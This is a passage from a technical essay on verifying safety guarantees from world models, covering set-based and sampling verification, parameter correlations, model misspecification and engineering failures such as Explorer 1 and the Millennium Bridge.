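$$\{c + \xi_1 g_1 + \dots + \xi_k g_k : -1 \le \xi_j \le 1\},$$

where $c$ is the centre and each vector $g_j$ adds a direction in which the state is uncertain. To rotate the set, the verifier rotates $c$ and every $g_j$, and the result is exact. An uncertain parameter makes this harder because it multiplies an uncertain state. For example, $(1 + 0.1\xi_1)(100 + 10\xi_2)$ contains the product $\xi_1\xi_2$, which an ordinary zonotope has to replace with a new, independent symbol. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) uses sets that can keep such products.

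A Taylor model also keeps track of the parameters. It describes the state as a polynomial in them, plus an interval for everything the polynomial leaves out. If early cases grow at a rate of $1 + 0.1\xi$ per week, with $\xi$ between −1 and 1, each initial case becomes

$$e^{1+0.1\xi} = 2.718 + 0.272\,\xi + 0.0136\,\xi^2 + r, \qquad |r| < 0.001$$

cases after one week. Later steps use the same $\xi$, so they never combine the count from fast growth with the rate from slow growth.

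These enclosures still widen over time. Ignoring rounding, the bound on the remainder in this example is about 0.02% of the central value after one week but more than 3% after five. Zonotopes gain new symbols at each step, and programs merge some into larger ones to keep the calculation manageable. A common remedy is to split the set into smaller pieces and enclose each separately. Dividing every parameter's range into ten parts gives 100 pieces for two parameters and 10 billion for ten, so a model with few parameters has a clear advantage.

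Some of the widening is real, and better arithmetic can't remove it. If the pendulum's constant $a$ is uncertain by 1% either way, the fastest and slowest pendulums in the set are a full swing apart after 100 swings. By then the reachable set includes every position in the swing. The verifier can instead look for a set of states that the system can't leave, and check that it contains no unsafe states. This is how the energy argument shows that a pendulum stays within 30 degrees however long it swings. *Data-driven and Model-based Verification* (Haesaert, Van den Hof and Abate, 2015) uses such sets to prove that linear systems stay safe indefinitely.

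Separate reachable sets for each moment also don't show which states can follow one another. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a resting pendulum that one disturbance moves slightly to the left or right. In the paper's model, the next two readings are then the same, but the reachable set for each reading contains both positions, so together the sets allow a pendulum that jumps from one side to the other. This matters for a limit on a total over time, though not for a rule that the angle must never exceed some limit. For example, fast and slow epidemics peak in different weeks, so adding up the highest possible count for every week exaggerates the total burden on a hospital. For a limit on a total to carry over to the real system, Lützow and colleagues require the model to reproduce every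 whole sequence of outputs that the system can produce, not just each output separately.

### A box around a tilted region

The largest avoidable loss can happen before the first step, when an engineer passes the confidence region to the verifier as one interval per parameter. Suppose a model has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, measured from their best estimates. The data determine their sum well and their difference badly, as often happens when the measurements depend mainly on one combination of parameters. Along the diagonal axes,

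$$s = \frac{u+v}{\sqrt2}, \qquad d = \frac{u-v}{\sqrt2},$$

the standard deviations are 0.01 and 1, and the errors in $s$ and $d$ are independent and normally distributed.

Since $u = (s+d)/\sqrt2$, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.01^2 + 1^2)/2} \approx 0.707$, as is that of $v$. The 95% range of each is about 1.39 either way. A verifier that receives only these two ranges has to allow for both parameters being at the top of their ranges at once, which would put $u + v$ off by 2.77. But $u + v = \sqrt2\,s$, which has a standard deviation of 0.014 and a 95% range of 0.028 either way. The box formed by the two separate ranges makes the prediction 100 times too wide, and it doesn't contain the true pair any more often than the thin 95% ellipse does.

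To keep the correlation, the engineer can pass on a zonotope that encloses the ellipse:

$$\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} = 0.0173\,\xi_1 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} + 1.73\,\xi_2 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When the verifier adds $u$ and $v$, the large $\xi_2$ terms cancel, leaving a range of $\pm 0.035$. This is slightly wider than 0.028 because the ellipse covers both parameters jointly. Rewriting the model in terms of $s$ and $d$ and drawing the box around those works equally well.

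No single change of axes will straighten a curved region, but the verifier can cut it into short pieces. Cutting also helps in the straight example, where dividing the long axis into 100 pieces and drawing an upright box around each one reduces the overestimate from a factor of 100 to a factor of about 2. This is practical when only one direction is long. With five long directions, 100 pieces along each would make 10 billion pieces in total.

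### Markov models with shared parameters

In a random system, the parameters determine probabilities instead of a single trajectory. A parametric Markov model writes each transition probability as a function of a few unknown constants. Take a household of three people in which one is infectious and the other two are susceptible. With $N = 3$, the SIR formula gives the probability that exactly one of the two catches the disease, which requires one infection followed by two recoveries:

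$$\frac{2R_0}{2R_0+3}\left(\frac{3}{R_0+3}\right)^2.$$

For $R_0$ between 1 and 4, this reaches a maximum of about 0.227 near $R_0 = 1.2$. Its values at the ends of the interval are 0.225 and 0.134, so checking only the ends would miss the maximum.

If the verifier instead keeps a separate interval for each transition, the infection has a probability between 0.40 and 0.73, and each recovery has a probability between 0.43 and 0.75. Combining the highest values gives $0.73 \times 0.75^2 \approx 0.41$. This is nearly twice the true maximum, because it uses $R_0 = 4$ for the infection and $R_0 = 1$ for the recoveries. In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) argue that in drone planning, treating the weather as independent across the drone's states can likewise make the result needlessly pessimistic.

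Shared parameters also help in learning from data. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) pools observations of all transitions that have the same formula. The resulting uncertainty set is a subset of the one without pooling. In the town of 1,000, pooling combines the data from all states with the same number of susceptible people, but it still leaves 999 separate probabilities to estimate. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) translates the interval for each formula into a constraint on the parameters. If the data show that the next event at $S = 500$ is an infection with probability between 0.45 and 0.55, then $R_0$ must lie between 1.64 and 2.44. Every other value of $S$ gives another range, and $R_0$ has to lie in all of them. For the final range to have 95% coverage, the 999 intervals have to share the permitted 5% error.

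For larger models, the formula for the risk can become a ratio of polynomials of very high degree. If the model also includes a choice of actions, as in a Markov decision process (MDP), the best choice can change with the parameters, and each choice may need its own formula. An alternative is to divide the parameter space into regions and prove that the specification holds or fails throughout each. Badings and colleagues cite results from this approach for an anonymity protocol with 8.4 million states and two parameters, where the specification holds on about 41% of the parameter space and fails on 54%, with the rest undecided. They say that the technique can't handle more than tens of parameters. If a confidence region for the parameters lies entirely within the 41%, the specification holds at every point in it, as a worst-case guarantee requires.

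### Averaging over the parameters

Bayesian verification replaces the worst case with an average. Haesaert and colleagues write $f_\psi(\theta)$ for the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ meets a specification $\psi$. Given data $Z$, their confidence that the real system meets it is

$$\int f_\psi(\theta)\,p(\theta \mid Z)\,d\theta,$$

where $p(\theta \mid Z)$ is the posterior distribution. They tested this on a linear system with two unknown parameters, whose output had to stay within 0.5 of zero for five steps. Before any data, with each parameter equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10, the confidence was 0.0165. After 200 noisy measurements of a safe system, it was 0.779.

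They then repeated the experiment 100 times for each of several systems. The average confidence was 0.73 for the same safe system, whose output can never exceed 0.30 within five steps. It was 0.34 for another system, whose output can reach 0.57 according to the model's equations and so violates the specification. The lower confidence is a useful warning. Because $f_\psi$ is either 0 or 1 here, the 0.34 reflects only ignorance about which parameters are true, not how often the system is safe. When the system is also random, the integral combines that ignorance with the system's randomness.

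### Sampling the parameters

Sampling methods also need a probability distribution over the parameters, but they only need to draw samples from it. In the simplest version, Badings and colleagues draw $N$ sets of parameters, calculate the risk for each, and take the highest. With confidence $c$, the next draw will have a risk no higher than this with probability at least $(1-c)^{1/N}$. This formula does not depend on the number of states or parameters.

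They applied a related result to a drone carrying a payload through a valley, in a model with 900 weather parameters and about 10,000 states. The drone met its specification if some flight plan gave it at least a 90% chance of arriving safely. Checking 5,000 samples took 9.5 minutes. Assuming all weather conditions were equally likely, they concluded with 99.99% confidence that such a plan exists on at least 90.6% of days. The plan can differ from day to day because they assumed the operator knows the weather before take-off. A health authority doesn't know $\beta$ before choosing a vaccination plan, so it needs one plan that works for all plausible values.

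Although the number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the model, the time for each sample does. In their work on continuous-time models, which includes the SIR epidemic with 140 people, Badings and colleagues report these times for checking 100 samples:

| Model | Parameters | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR, 140 people | 2 | 9,996 | 49 minutes |
| SIR, 140 people, approximate | 2 | 9,996 | 9 minutes |
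| Factory, smaller | 13 | 58,400 | 47 seconds |
| Factory, larger | 13 | 2,546,432 | 73 minutes |

The town of 1,000 has about 50 times as many states as the SIR model in the table. The approximate method saves time by leaving out states the system is unlikely to reach. It then bounds the error by assuming that the omitted states are all favourable or all unfavourable.

Badings and colleagues also show that ignoring correlations between results can make the guarantee much weaker. For one model with 25 quantities of interest, 100 samples gave 99% confidence that a new draw would fall within all 25 predicted ranges at least 84.8% of the time. Analysing each quantity separately and combining the bounds reduced that minimum to 4.5%.

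Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, approximate the whole risk function by fitting a polynomial to the risks at sampled parameter values, with an error margin that holds for all but a small fraction of the parameter distribution. They then search for the best or worst parameters by repeatedly dividing the parameter space into smaller rectangles. On 2,997 test problems, this search solved fewer cases than their earlier optimiser, but when both succeeded, it was usually faster and often found slightly better values.

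Chi and colleagues state that, without another verification step, their guarantee applies to the sampling distribution and not to every parameter value. One way to cover every value is to bound how fast the risk can change. If the risk changes by at most 0.5 per unit change in $R_0$, and we calculate it at intervals of 0.02, then the risk at any value in between is at most 0.005 higher than at the nearest calculated value. But the number of calculations again grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A model with few parameters therefore needs much less computation for a worst-case proof, but it doesn't need fewer samples for a statement about most of a distribution.

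### Fifty-nine runs of a reactor code

Nuclear engineers have used the same kind of sampling for decades. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses coolant, the metal cladding around the fuel heats up. American rules limit the cladding temperature to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Regulators originally required deliberately pessimistic calculations, but in 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also allowed "best-estimate" calculations, which use realistic physics, as long as the applicant accounts for the uncertainty. The computer codes for these calculations have many uncertain inputs, such as heat-transfer coefficients and reactor power, and a single run can take hours or days.

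GRS, a German reactor-safety organisation, based its method for choosing the number of runs on a formula from the statistician Samuel Wilks. Each run draws all the uncertain inputs at random from their assumed distributions and produces one peak temperature. Let $T_{95}$ be the temperature that 95% of such runs would stay below. The probability that $n$ independent runs all stay below it is $0.95^n$. Otherwise, the hottest run is at least as hot as $T_{95}$. To make this happen with 95% confidence, we need

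$$1 - 0.95^n \ge 0.95, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4.$$

With 58 runs the confidence is 94.9%, and with 59 it is 95.2%. Engineers therefore run the code 59 times and, if the hottest result is below the limit, claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible accidents would also stay below it (a 95/95 statement). The number of uncertain inputs doesn't change how many runs are needed, because each run yields a single temperature. Setting both probabilities to 0.95 in Badings and colleagues' formula also gives 59.

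The statement sets no limit on how hot the remaining 5% of cases might get. Suppose an expert gives $\beta = 3$ a probability of 1% in the epidemic model. More than half of batches of 59 draws would miss that value, although a town with it has a 0.66 risk of exceeding 250 infectious people. A 95/95 statement may be acceptable for an accident that is itself very rare, but it is much weaker for an AI system whose search for plans could lead it to conditions that the samples missed.

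The result also depends on the input distributions and the physics in the code. If the code leaves out a way for the cladding to heat up, all 59 runs leave it out too. Engineers also lose the stated confidence if they repeat a failed batch until one passes. For a reactor that would exceed the limit in 6% of cases, a single batch passes by luck 2.6% of the time, but the chance that at least one of five batches passes is about 12%. An applicant who has to meet limits on several quantities, such as temperature and oxidation, needs 93 runs for a joint statement about two quantities and 124 for three.

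### Neural-network dynamics

If the dynamics are modelled by a neural network, a verifier can use the same methods, but the set it has to enclose may include no parameter uncertainty, because the weights are fixed after training. The proof then covers only that network, and an engineer still has to bound the difference between the network and the real system, for example by adding a bounded disturbance at each step.

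The enclosure is also harder to keep tight. In many networks, a unit passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. With 64 units of this kind, the first layer of the pendulum network alone can divide the plane of angle and speed into 2,081 pieces, each with its own formula. The verifier can follow the pieces separately, which multiplies the work at every step, or cover several with one larger set. Because the network predicts only a hundredth of a second ahead, five seconds of motion takes 500 steps. If each step widens the enclosure by 1%, it ends up about 145 times too wide. A verifier using the pendulum equations can take longer steps and also use the energy argument, which need not hold for the network.

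Allowing for uncertainty in the weights brings back the box problem on a larger scale. If 64 weights have independent errors of the same size, a box allows all of them to be wrong in the same direction, which makes the range for their sum eight times too wide. Correlations between the weights can make this overestimate worse.

Sampling avoids this calculation. An engineer could train 59 networks from random starting weights on randomly chosen data and take the most dangerous prediction. But the resulting 95/95 statement would apply only to the networks that this training procedure produces. If none of the data came from a pendulum in a clock, all 59 networks could miss the push that keeps it swinging.

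Delgrange similarly argues that existing estimates of the difference between a learned model and its environment tend to be loose, and often assume that the system has explored every state or that its data will keep coming from the same distribution. Neither assumption holds when a controller changes its behaviour and starts visiting new states. He proposes updating the error estimates during operation and using them to limit how far ahead the system plans with the model. This would help where new data show the model's errors, but the verifier would still need some other bound on the error in states the system hasn't visited.

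## What happens when the equations are wrong

A confidence region allows for uncertainty about the parameters of the equations, but not about the equations themselves. The equations are structurally misspecified when no parameter values make them true of the system. In Nancy Reid's (2024) notation, the data come from a distribution $m(y)$, the modeller fits a family of distributions $f(y;\theta)$, and $f(\cdot\,;\theta)$ differs from $m$ for every $\theta$. The clock pendulum and the two villages modelled as one town are examples.

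The fitting program still returns an answer. In 1982 the econometrician Halbert White showed that the maximum-likelihood estimate from a wrong model converges to a definite limit as data accumulate. This limit is the pseudo-true parameter, the value at which the wrong model comes closest to the process that produced the data:

$$\theta^\dagger = \arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_m\!\left[\log f(Y;\theta)\right].$$

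If the errors are normally distributed with constant variance, $\theta^\dagger$ minimizes the average squared difference between the model's predictions and reality. The average is taken over the measured conditions, so measuring under different conditions can change $\theta^\dagger$. As data accumulate, the confidence region shrinks around $\theta^\dagger$, just as it would around the true value if the equations were right.

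Some misspecification does little harm. A straight-line fit can recover the right slope even if the modeller assumes the wrong distribution for the errors. But White warns that the standard tests, including the likelihood-ratio test, are invalid for a misspecified model, and he gives more general statistics to replace them. With these, a 95% region can contain $\theta^\dagger$ 95% of the time, but it is no closer to the physical value.

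### A machine that loses efficiency

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) illustrate the problem with what they call a simple machine. Someone puts in effort $x$ and the machine delivers work $y$. In the model, work is proportional to effort, $y = \beta x$. The real machine loses some work to friction, and loses a larger share as the effort rises:

$$\zeta(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ has a physical meaning, the machine's efficiency at very low effort, and its true value is 0.65. The table gives estimates of $\beta$, with standard deviations in brackets, from O'Hagan's 2015 talk on the same example, *Inverting an Imperfect Model*.

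| Measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

The bottom row gives the pseudo-true values. One machine has three of them because the best straight line through a curve depends on which part of the curve is fitted. In the middle column, the true value is 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and more than 6 with 91. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval from this range contains the true value, 0.65, for about one in six data sets with 11 measurements and about one in a thousand with 31.

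Suppose a safety limit forbids the machine from delivering more than 0.6 units of work per unit of effort. With 91 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the 95% interval for $\beta$ runs from about 0.547 to 0.595, so a verifier would certify that the machine meets the limit. But the real machine exceeds the limit whenever the effort is below about 1.7, which is well inside the range of the data. With only 11 measurements, the interval would have reached 0.62, and the verifier would not have certified the machine.

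### Adding a discrepancy function

In 2001 Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed adding an unknown function to the model to represent whatever it gets wrong. For the simple machine, each measurement $z_i$ becomes

$$z_i = \beta x_i + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement error and $\delta$ is the discrepancy function. They gave $\delta$ a Gaussian process prior, which is a probability distribution over curves. The usual choice favours smooth curves that stay near zero.

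This works well for predictions within the range of the data. O'Hagan reports that the prediction at an effort of 1.5 is correct and improves with more measurements. The interval for $\beta$ also becomes much wider and stops getting worse as data are added, but it still does not contain 0.65.

More data can't solve this, because $\beta$ and $\delta$ are not separately identifiable. For any value of $\beta$, the curve $\delta(x) = \zeta(x) - \beta x$ fits reality exactly. Unlimited data would determine $\zeta$ over the measured range but still allow every value of $\beta$. The prior then determines which values are favoured, and a prior for small discrepancies favours values of $\beta$ that keep $\delta$ small. This draws the estimate towards a good straight-line fit rather than towards 0.65.

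Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, list the estimates that Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan obtained. With the generic prior, the estimate was 0.535 from 31 measurements and 0.533 from 61. Both are further from the truth than the plain straight-line fit, which tends to 0.566 over almost the same range. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added what an engineer might know about friction, namely that the discrepancy and its slope are zero at zero effort and that the discrepancy falls as effort rises. They imposed the last condition at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The estimates rose to 0.641 and 0.638. Li and Xiong comment that such detailed conditions on the slope of an unknown function are hard to obtain in practice.

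Parameter estimates can depend heavily on what the modeller assumes. Li and Xiong simulate a ball falling for one second with air resistance, then estimate gravity using a model that ignores the air. The true value in the simulation is 10 metres per second squared, but the best fit gives 7.41. Their own method separates the error due to missing physics from the error due to a wrong parameter value, but the modeller must first state the average size of the error due to missing physics.

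| Assumed average error from ignoring air resistance | Value of gravity this implies |
|---|---|
| Zero over the whole second | 7.76 |
| Zero over the first half-second | 8.94 |
| 0.374 metres over the whole second | 10 |

The second assumption is reasonable, since air resistance matters little while the ball is slow. The third gives the right answer, but only someone who already knew the effect of the air could supply the figure. *The ball-drop model*, a teaching example from the Nuclear TALENT series of nuclear-physics courses, also finds that a generic discrepancy predicts well for times when there are data, but that estimating gravity reliably requires a more informed one.

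Statisticians are still working on this problem. Myhill, Martinez and Russcher (2026), in *Shrinkage-Constrained Functional Calibration for Complex Computer Models*, keep each parameter close to an existing best estimate and let it vary with the conditions only as much as fitting the data requires. They also constrain the discrepancy so that it can't reproduce the effect of changing the parameters. This should help when the best estimate comes from good independent experiments, but if the estimate is wrong, the method keeps the parameter near it anyway. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) says that the prior must constrain either the parameters or the discrepancy well.

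A discrepancy function is most useful for a guarantee that stays within tested conditions. O'Hagan's data stop at an effort of 4, and he found that extra measurements didn't help predict the result at 6. The interval at 6 happened to include the true value, but he warns that predictions get worse at higher efforts.

### A probability of error at each step

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the chance of a wrong model in the guarantee itself. Suppose the specification covers $n$ steps, and there is reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. If someone has proved that a policy is safe in the model, then it should be safe in reality with probability at least

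$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

At $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, $(1 - \epsilon)^n = 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. A model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step therefore supports only a 37% guarantee over 1,000 steps. Raising the guarantee to 95% would require an $\epsilon$ of about 0.00005, or one error in 20,000 steps.

For a random system, we can say the model is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ if, in every state the system can reach, the model's probability for any set of next states differs from the true probability by at most $\epsilon$. We can then pair the model's random transitions with the real system's so that they agree with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ at each step, whatever happened before. Multiplying these bounds shows that they agree for all $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$.

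The phrase "whatever happened before" is essential. Suppose that every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one error, equally likely to fall at any step. The chance of an error at each step is 0.001, but every run contains an error, so the guarantee always fails. Suppose instead that the model is wrong at every step in one town in 1,000 and right at every step in the others. The chance at each step is again 0.001, but the guarantee holds with probability 99.9%. The formula can therefore be too optimistic, as in the first case, or far too pessimistic, as in the second. Structural errors tend to resemble the second case, because missing physics is missing at every step.

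It also treats every error as disastrous. In the epidemic, a 1% error in $R_0$ changes the probability that the next event is an infection by at most 0.0025. A large outbreak has about 1,600 events, and $0.9975^{1600}$ is about 0.02. But the same error moves the peak by about three people, which hardly matters for a limit of 250.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer the calculation as a very simple example and assume $\epsilon$ without deriving it. Testing could supply a bound. If steps are independent, about 58,400 in a row without an error would show with 95% confidence that $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00005. That takes 59 runs of 1,000 steps, the same number of runs that reactor engineers need and for the same reason. But an engineer who can watch the real system safely complete 59 runs under the new policy can already say, with 95% confidence and without a world model, that at least 95% of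 such runs will be safe.

The model keeps the advantage that engineers can test its predictions on data from other policies before trying the new one. But the $\epsilon$ they obtain applies only to the states those policies visited. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves criticise safety testing for the same weakness. A million safe miles by an autonomous vehicle, they point out, show a low failure rate only in the same operating conditions, and they advise assuming that powerful AI will create new ones. An argument from physics could avoid this limit by showing that everything the equations omit is too small to matter in any state the specification allows.

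### When small errors grow

In some systems, an error too small to notice in one step changes everything a few steps later. Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith argued in 2014 that this makes many long-range probability forecasts unreliable. Their example is a pond of fish, whose population $x$ is a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The model says that the next population is $y = 4x(1-x)$. The true next population is

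$$y - 0.02\,y(1-y),$$

so the model's error in one step is never more than 0.005.

Chaotic equations such as these also magnify small errors in the starting value. Forecasters usually deal with this by running the model from many plausible starting values and reporting probabilities. Frigg and colleagues accept this remedy when the equations are right, but argue that it fails when they are slightly wrong. If the population starts between 0.2999 and 0.3001, the model predicts that it will be between about 0.42 and 0.48 after eight steps. The true range is about 0.32 to 0.37, so the forecast gives zero probability to every value that can occur.

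Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that this is an argument by analogy, and that the analogy between the pond and climate models is weak for many climate projections. Those projections concern averages over long periods, not the state on a particular day. The pond example supports their reply. Although the model's forecast for the eighth step is useless, it predicts that the population will exceed 0.9 about 20.5% of the time in the long run, close to the true figure of about 20.3%.

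Frigg and colleagues had also appealed to theorems about structural stability. A system is structurally stable if, after any small enough change to its equations, a continuous deformation matches the new trajectories to the old ones. Many systems lack this property. Lucas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Winsberg replied in 2019 that these theorems don't show that small errors commonly ruin forecasts, because structural stability is a poor guide to how far or how fast predictions diverge. The two pond equations support this objection, because their forecasts separate within eight steps even though a continuous deformation matches their trajectories.

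The replies seem right that the argument has limits. In a damped pendulum, friction shrinks small differences, so a small error in the equations need not ruin a long forecast. But a safety specification often concerns a particular period, and an accurate long-run frequency of bed shortages, for example, doesn't show whether a hospital will run out of beds this winter. Anyone who offers a guarantee for a particular period has to show how errors grow in that system.

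Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the related objection that chaos may make an accurate world model impossible. They answer that the model should include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is unreliable. In the pond, a verifier could allow an unknown error of up to 0.005 at every step. The resulting enclosure would always contain the true population, but starting from 0.3, it would cover everything from 0 to 1 after seven steps, so the guarantee would no longer rule anything out.

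### Looking for the error in the data

The most direct check is to look for a pattern in the residuals, the differences between the measurements and the fitted model. In the simple machine, with data between 0.1 and 4, the straight line is too low for efforts below about 3 and too high above that. O'Hagan notes that even here it takes a lot of data to see the curve. The standard deviations in his table imply a measurement error of about 0.25, while the gap between the line and the truth is typically about 0.05. With 91 measurements, even a test designed specifically for this curve would detect it in only about 40% of data sets, and it would need about 230 measurements to detect it in 80%. The 95% interval for $\beta$ almost always misses the true value with far fewer measurements than that.

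Passing an ordinary residual test is weak evidence that the equations are right, because a small data set makes the model more likely to pass. The National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* describes a better test for safety, which checks whether the quantity of interest lies within a stated tolerance of the model's prediction. An engineer can compute a confidence interval for the difference between the two and accept the model only if the whole interval is within the tolerance. A small data set then gives a wide interval, and the model fails.

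White's tests compare the average curvature of the log-likelihood with the variance of its slope. If the model is right, the two are equal at the true parameters, so a mismatch shows that something is wrong. Another check fits the model separately to different conditions. In O'Hagan's table, with 31 measurements in each range, the estimates are 0.656 for low efforts and 0.529 for high efforts, a difference of about three standard deviations. With 11 measurements in each range, the estimates are 0.549 and 0.533, too close for the check to detect a problem.

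A set-membership region also reveals an error if it becomes empty, but a loose noise limit can prevent that. Suppose the simple machine's gauge is never wrong by more than 0.1, but a cautious engineer allows for 0.2. Even with unlimited data between 0.1 and 4, every $\beta$ from about 0.541 to 0.567 remains consistent with the measurements. The set never contains 0.65, but the extra allowance for noise keeps it from becoming empty, so the missing friction goes undetected.

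Monitoring continues these checks while the system operates. Its limits are clearest when an effect starts suddenly. Suppose that $\beta = 2$ and that clinics keep the average infectious period to one week. When more than 100 people are infectious at the same time, the clinics close and the average rises to two weeks. The SIR equations predict a peak of 153 infectious people, but the real peak is about 337.

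Before the hundredth case, the town behaves exactly as the equations predict. Any test is a rule that turns a record of data into an alarm or no alarm. If each possible record so far is as likely in one town as in another, the rule raises an alarm equally often in both, so it can't distinguish the town whose clinics will close from the one whose clinics will stay open. This is true of residual tests, empty-set checks and any other possible monitor, however much data they use, as long as none of the data come from conditions in which the effect occurs. Only information from another source helps, such as a count of the clinic's beds.

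Once the clinics close, recoveries fall to half the expected rate, and good daily records could show this within a few days. The number of infectious people passes 250 about eight days after it passes 100, so the authority would have less than a week to act. There may be no time to act before a bridge collapses, because the effect missing from the equations can appear at the same time as the accident.

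### How learned dynamics go wrong

A neural network avoids some of these errors. With enough measurements of the simple machine, it would learn the curve between efforts of 0.1 and 4 instead of fitting a straight line to it. It might also do better outside that range. Many networks continue in a straight line far from their data. A network that had learned the curve perfectly up to 4, and then continued at the slope it had there, would predict 3.07 units of work at an effort of 6, where the true figure is 3.00 and the mechanistic line gives 3.40. At an effort of 20, however, the network would predict 9.4, and the true figure is 6.5.

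The mechanistic model is easier to check because its parameter describes a physical property of the machine. An engineer who suspects an error can run the machine at very low effort and measure an efficiency near 0.65, which contradicts a fitted value of 0.57. The engineer can't check a network's weights this way. The network's errors can also differ from one training run to the next and vary irregularly between nearby states, so a check at one effort is weaker evidence about its accuracy at another. Neither model would predict that a gear slips at an effort of 5 if all the data stop at 4.

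## Engineering failures caused by physics missing from the model

Systems that competent engineers had modelled with well-established equations have failed because the models left out relevant physics. Four well-documented cases involve a satellite, a footbridge, a rocket booster and a power grid. In some cases, a wider range of parameter values would have included the failure, but in others no range could have included it.

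### Explorer 1

Explorer 1, the first American satellite, was long and thin. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) put it into orbit in early 1958, spinning about its long axis roughly 11 times a second, and expected that axis to keep pointing the same way. Within one orbit of about 90 minutes, changes in the strength of its radio signal showed that the axis was tracing a cone, tilted about 60 degrees from the cone's centre line. The satellite eventually turned end over end.

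The expected motion follows from Euler's 1750 equations for a rigid body. *Effects of Energy Dissipation on the Free Body Motions of Spacecraft* (Likins, 1966), a JPL report, sets out their predictions. A body's moment of inertia about an axis measures how hard it is to change its spin about that axis. A rigid body's spin is stable about the axis with the largest moment or the smallest. Explorer 1's long axis had the smallest, about one seventy-fifth of the moment about an axis through its side, so a rigid Explorer 1 would have kept spinning about it as planned.

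The real satellite had four flexible wire antennas, which bent back and forth as it turned and converted some of its energy of rotation into heat. Write $H$ for the satellite's angular momentum, which stays constant as long as nothing outside twists the satellite. Let $I_a$ be the moment of inertia about the long axis, $I_t$ the moment about an axis across it, and $\theta$ the angle between the long axis and the direction of the angular momentum. The energy of rotation is

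$$T = \frac{H^2}{2}\left(\frac{\cos^2\theta}{I_a} + \frac{\sin^2\theta}{I_t}\right).$$

A rigid body can't lose energy internally, so $T$ and $H$ are both constant and $\theta$ can't change. When the antennas bend, $T$ falls but $H$ doesn't. Since $I_a$ is much smaller than $I_t$, $T$ can fall only if $\theta$ grows. At 60 degrees, the satellite has 26% of its original rotational energy. At 90 degrees it has 1.3%, the least possible for that angular momentum, and it turns end over end about once every seven seconds.

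No range of parameter values could have covered this failure. The rigid equations keep $\theta$ constant for every $I_a$ and $I_t$, so a verifier could have proved, for every satellite in the uncertainty set, that the axis would hold its direction. Adding a term for energy loss changes the structure of the equations and invalidates the proof, because any steady loss, however small, eventually tips the satellite over.

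The next satellites were a fairly direct test of the explanation. JPL removed the wire antennas from Explorer 3, which then took a week to reach the 60-degree tilt that Explorer 1 had reached in one orbit. It still tipped over, presumably because the rest of the structure also lost some energy as it flexed. Explorer 4, which also lacked the antennas, was tumbling after eight to ten days.

Likins admits that nobody had proved the energy argument rigorously, and he describes idealised flexible bodies that can spin stably about the axis with the smallest moment of inertia. Predicting how fast a satellite will tip is even harder. For a damper made from a ring partly filled with mercury, the simple energy calculation gave a characteristic time of 14 seconds for a wobble to die away, while a more complete analysis gave an upper estimate of 17 minutes. An engineer can therefore know which effect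 is missing and which way it pushes the system, but not when it will matter.

Astronomers already knew the principle. Ronald Bracewell, a radio astronomer at Stanford, knew that collisions in a rotating cloud of gas use up energy and flatten it into a disc. By Likins's account, Bracewell anticipated Explorer 1's behaviour while tracking Sputnik 1. The University of Houston's *Moment of Inertia*, a radio script that draws on a talk Likins gave in 1985, adds that Bracewell called JPL with a warning, but security staff wouldn't let him speak to the engineers. If that is right, an outsider who knew the principle would have caught the error by auditing the equations.

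Designers soon learned to use the effect to stabilise satellites. *Spin Decay, Spin-Precession Damping, and Spin-Axis Drift of the Telstar Satellite* (1963) requires the communications satellite to spin about the axis with the largest moment of inertia. Energy loss then pulls the axis back into place, so designers can rely on the satellite's stability without knowing how large the loss is.

### The London Millennium Bridge

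When the London Millennium Bridge opened in 2000, the crowd made it sway sideways with accelerations of up to about a quarter of gravity. Engineers had previously paid little attention to sideways vibration because a walker's sideways push is about a tenth as strong as the downward one, and they assumed that the left and right pushes of a crowd walking out of step would nearly cancel.

A simple version of that model treats the deck as a mass on a spring:

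$$m\ddot{x} + c_0\dot{x} + kx = F(t).$$

Here $x$ is how far the deck has moved sideways, $m$ is its mass, $k$ its stiffness and $c_0$ its damping, which makes vibrations die away. $F(t)$ is the total sideways push from the walkers. The error was to assume that $F$ doesn't depend on how the deck is moving.

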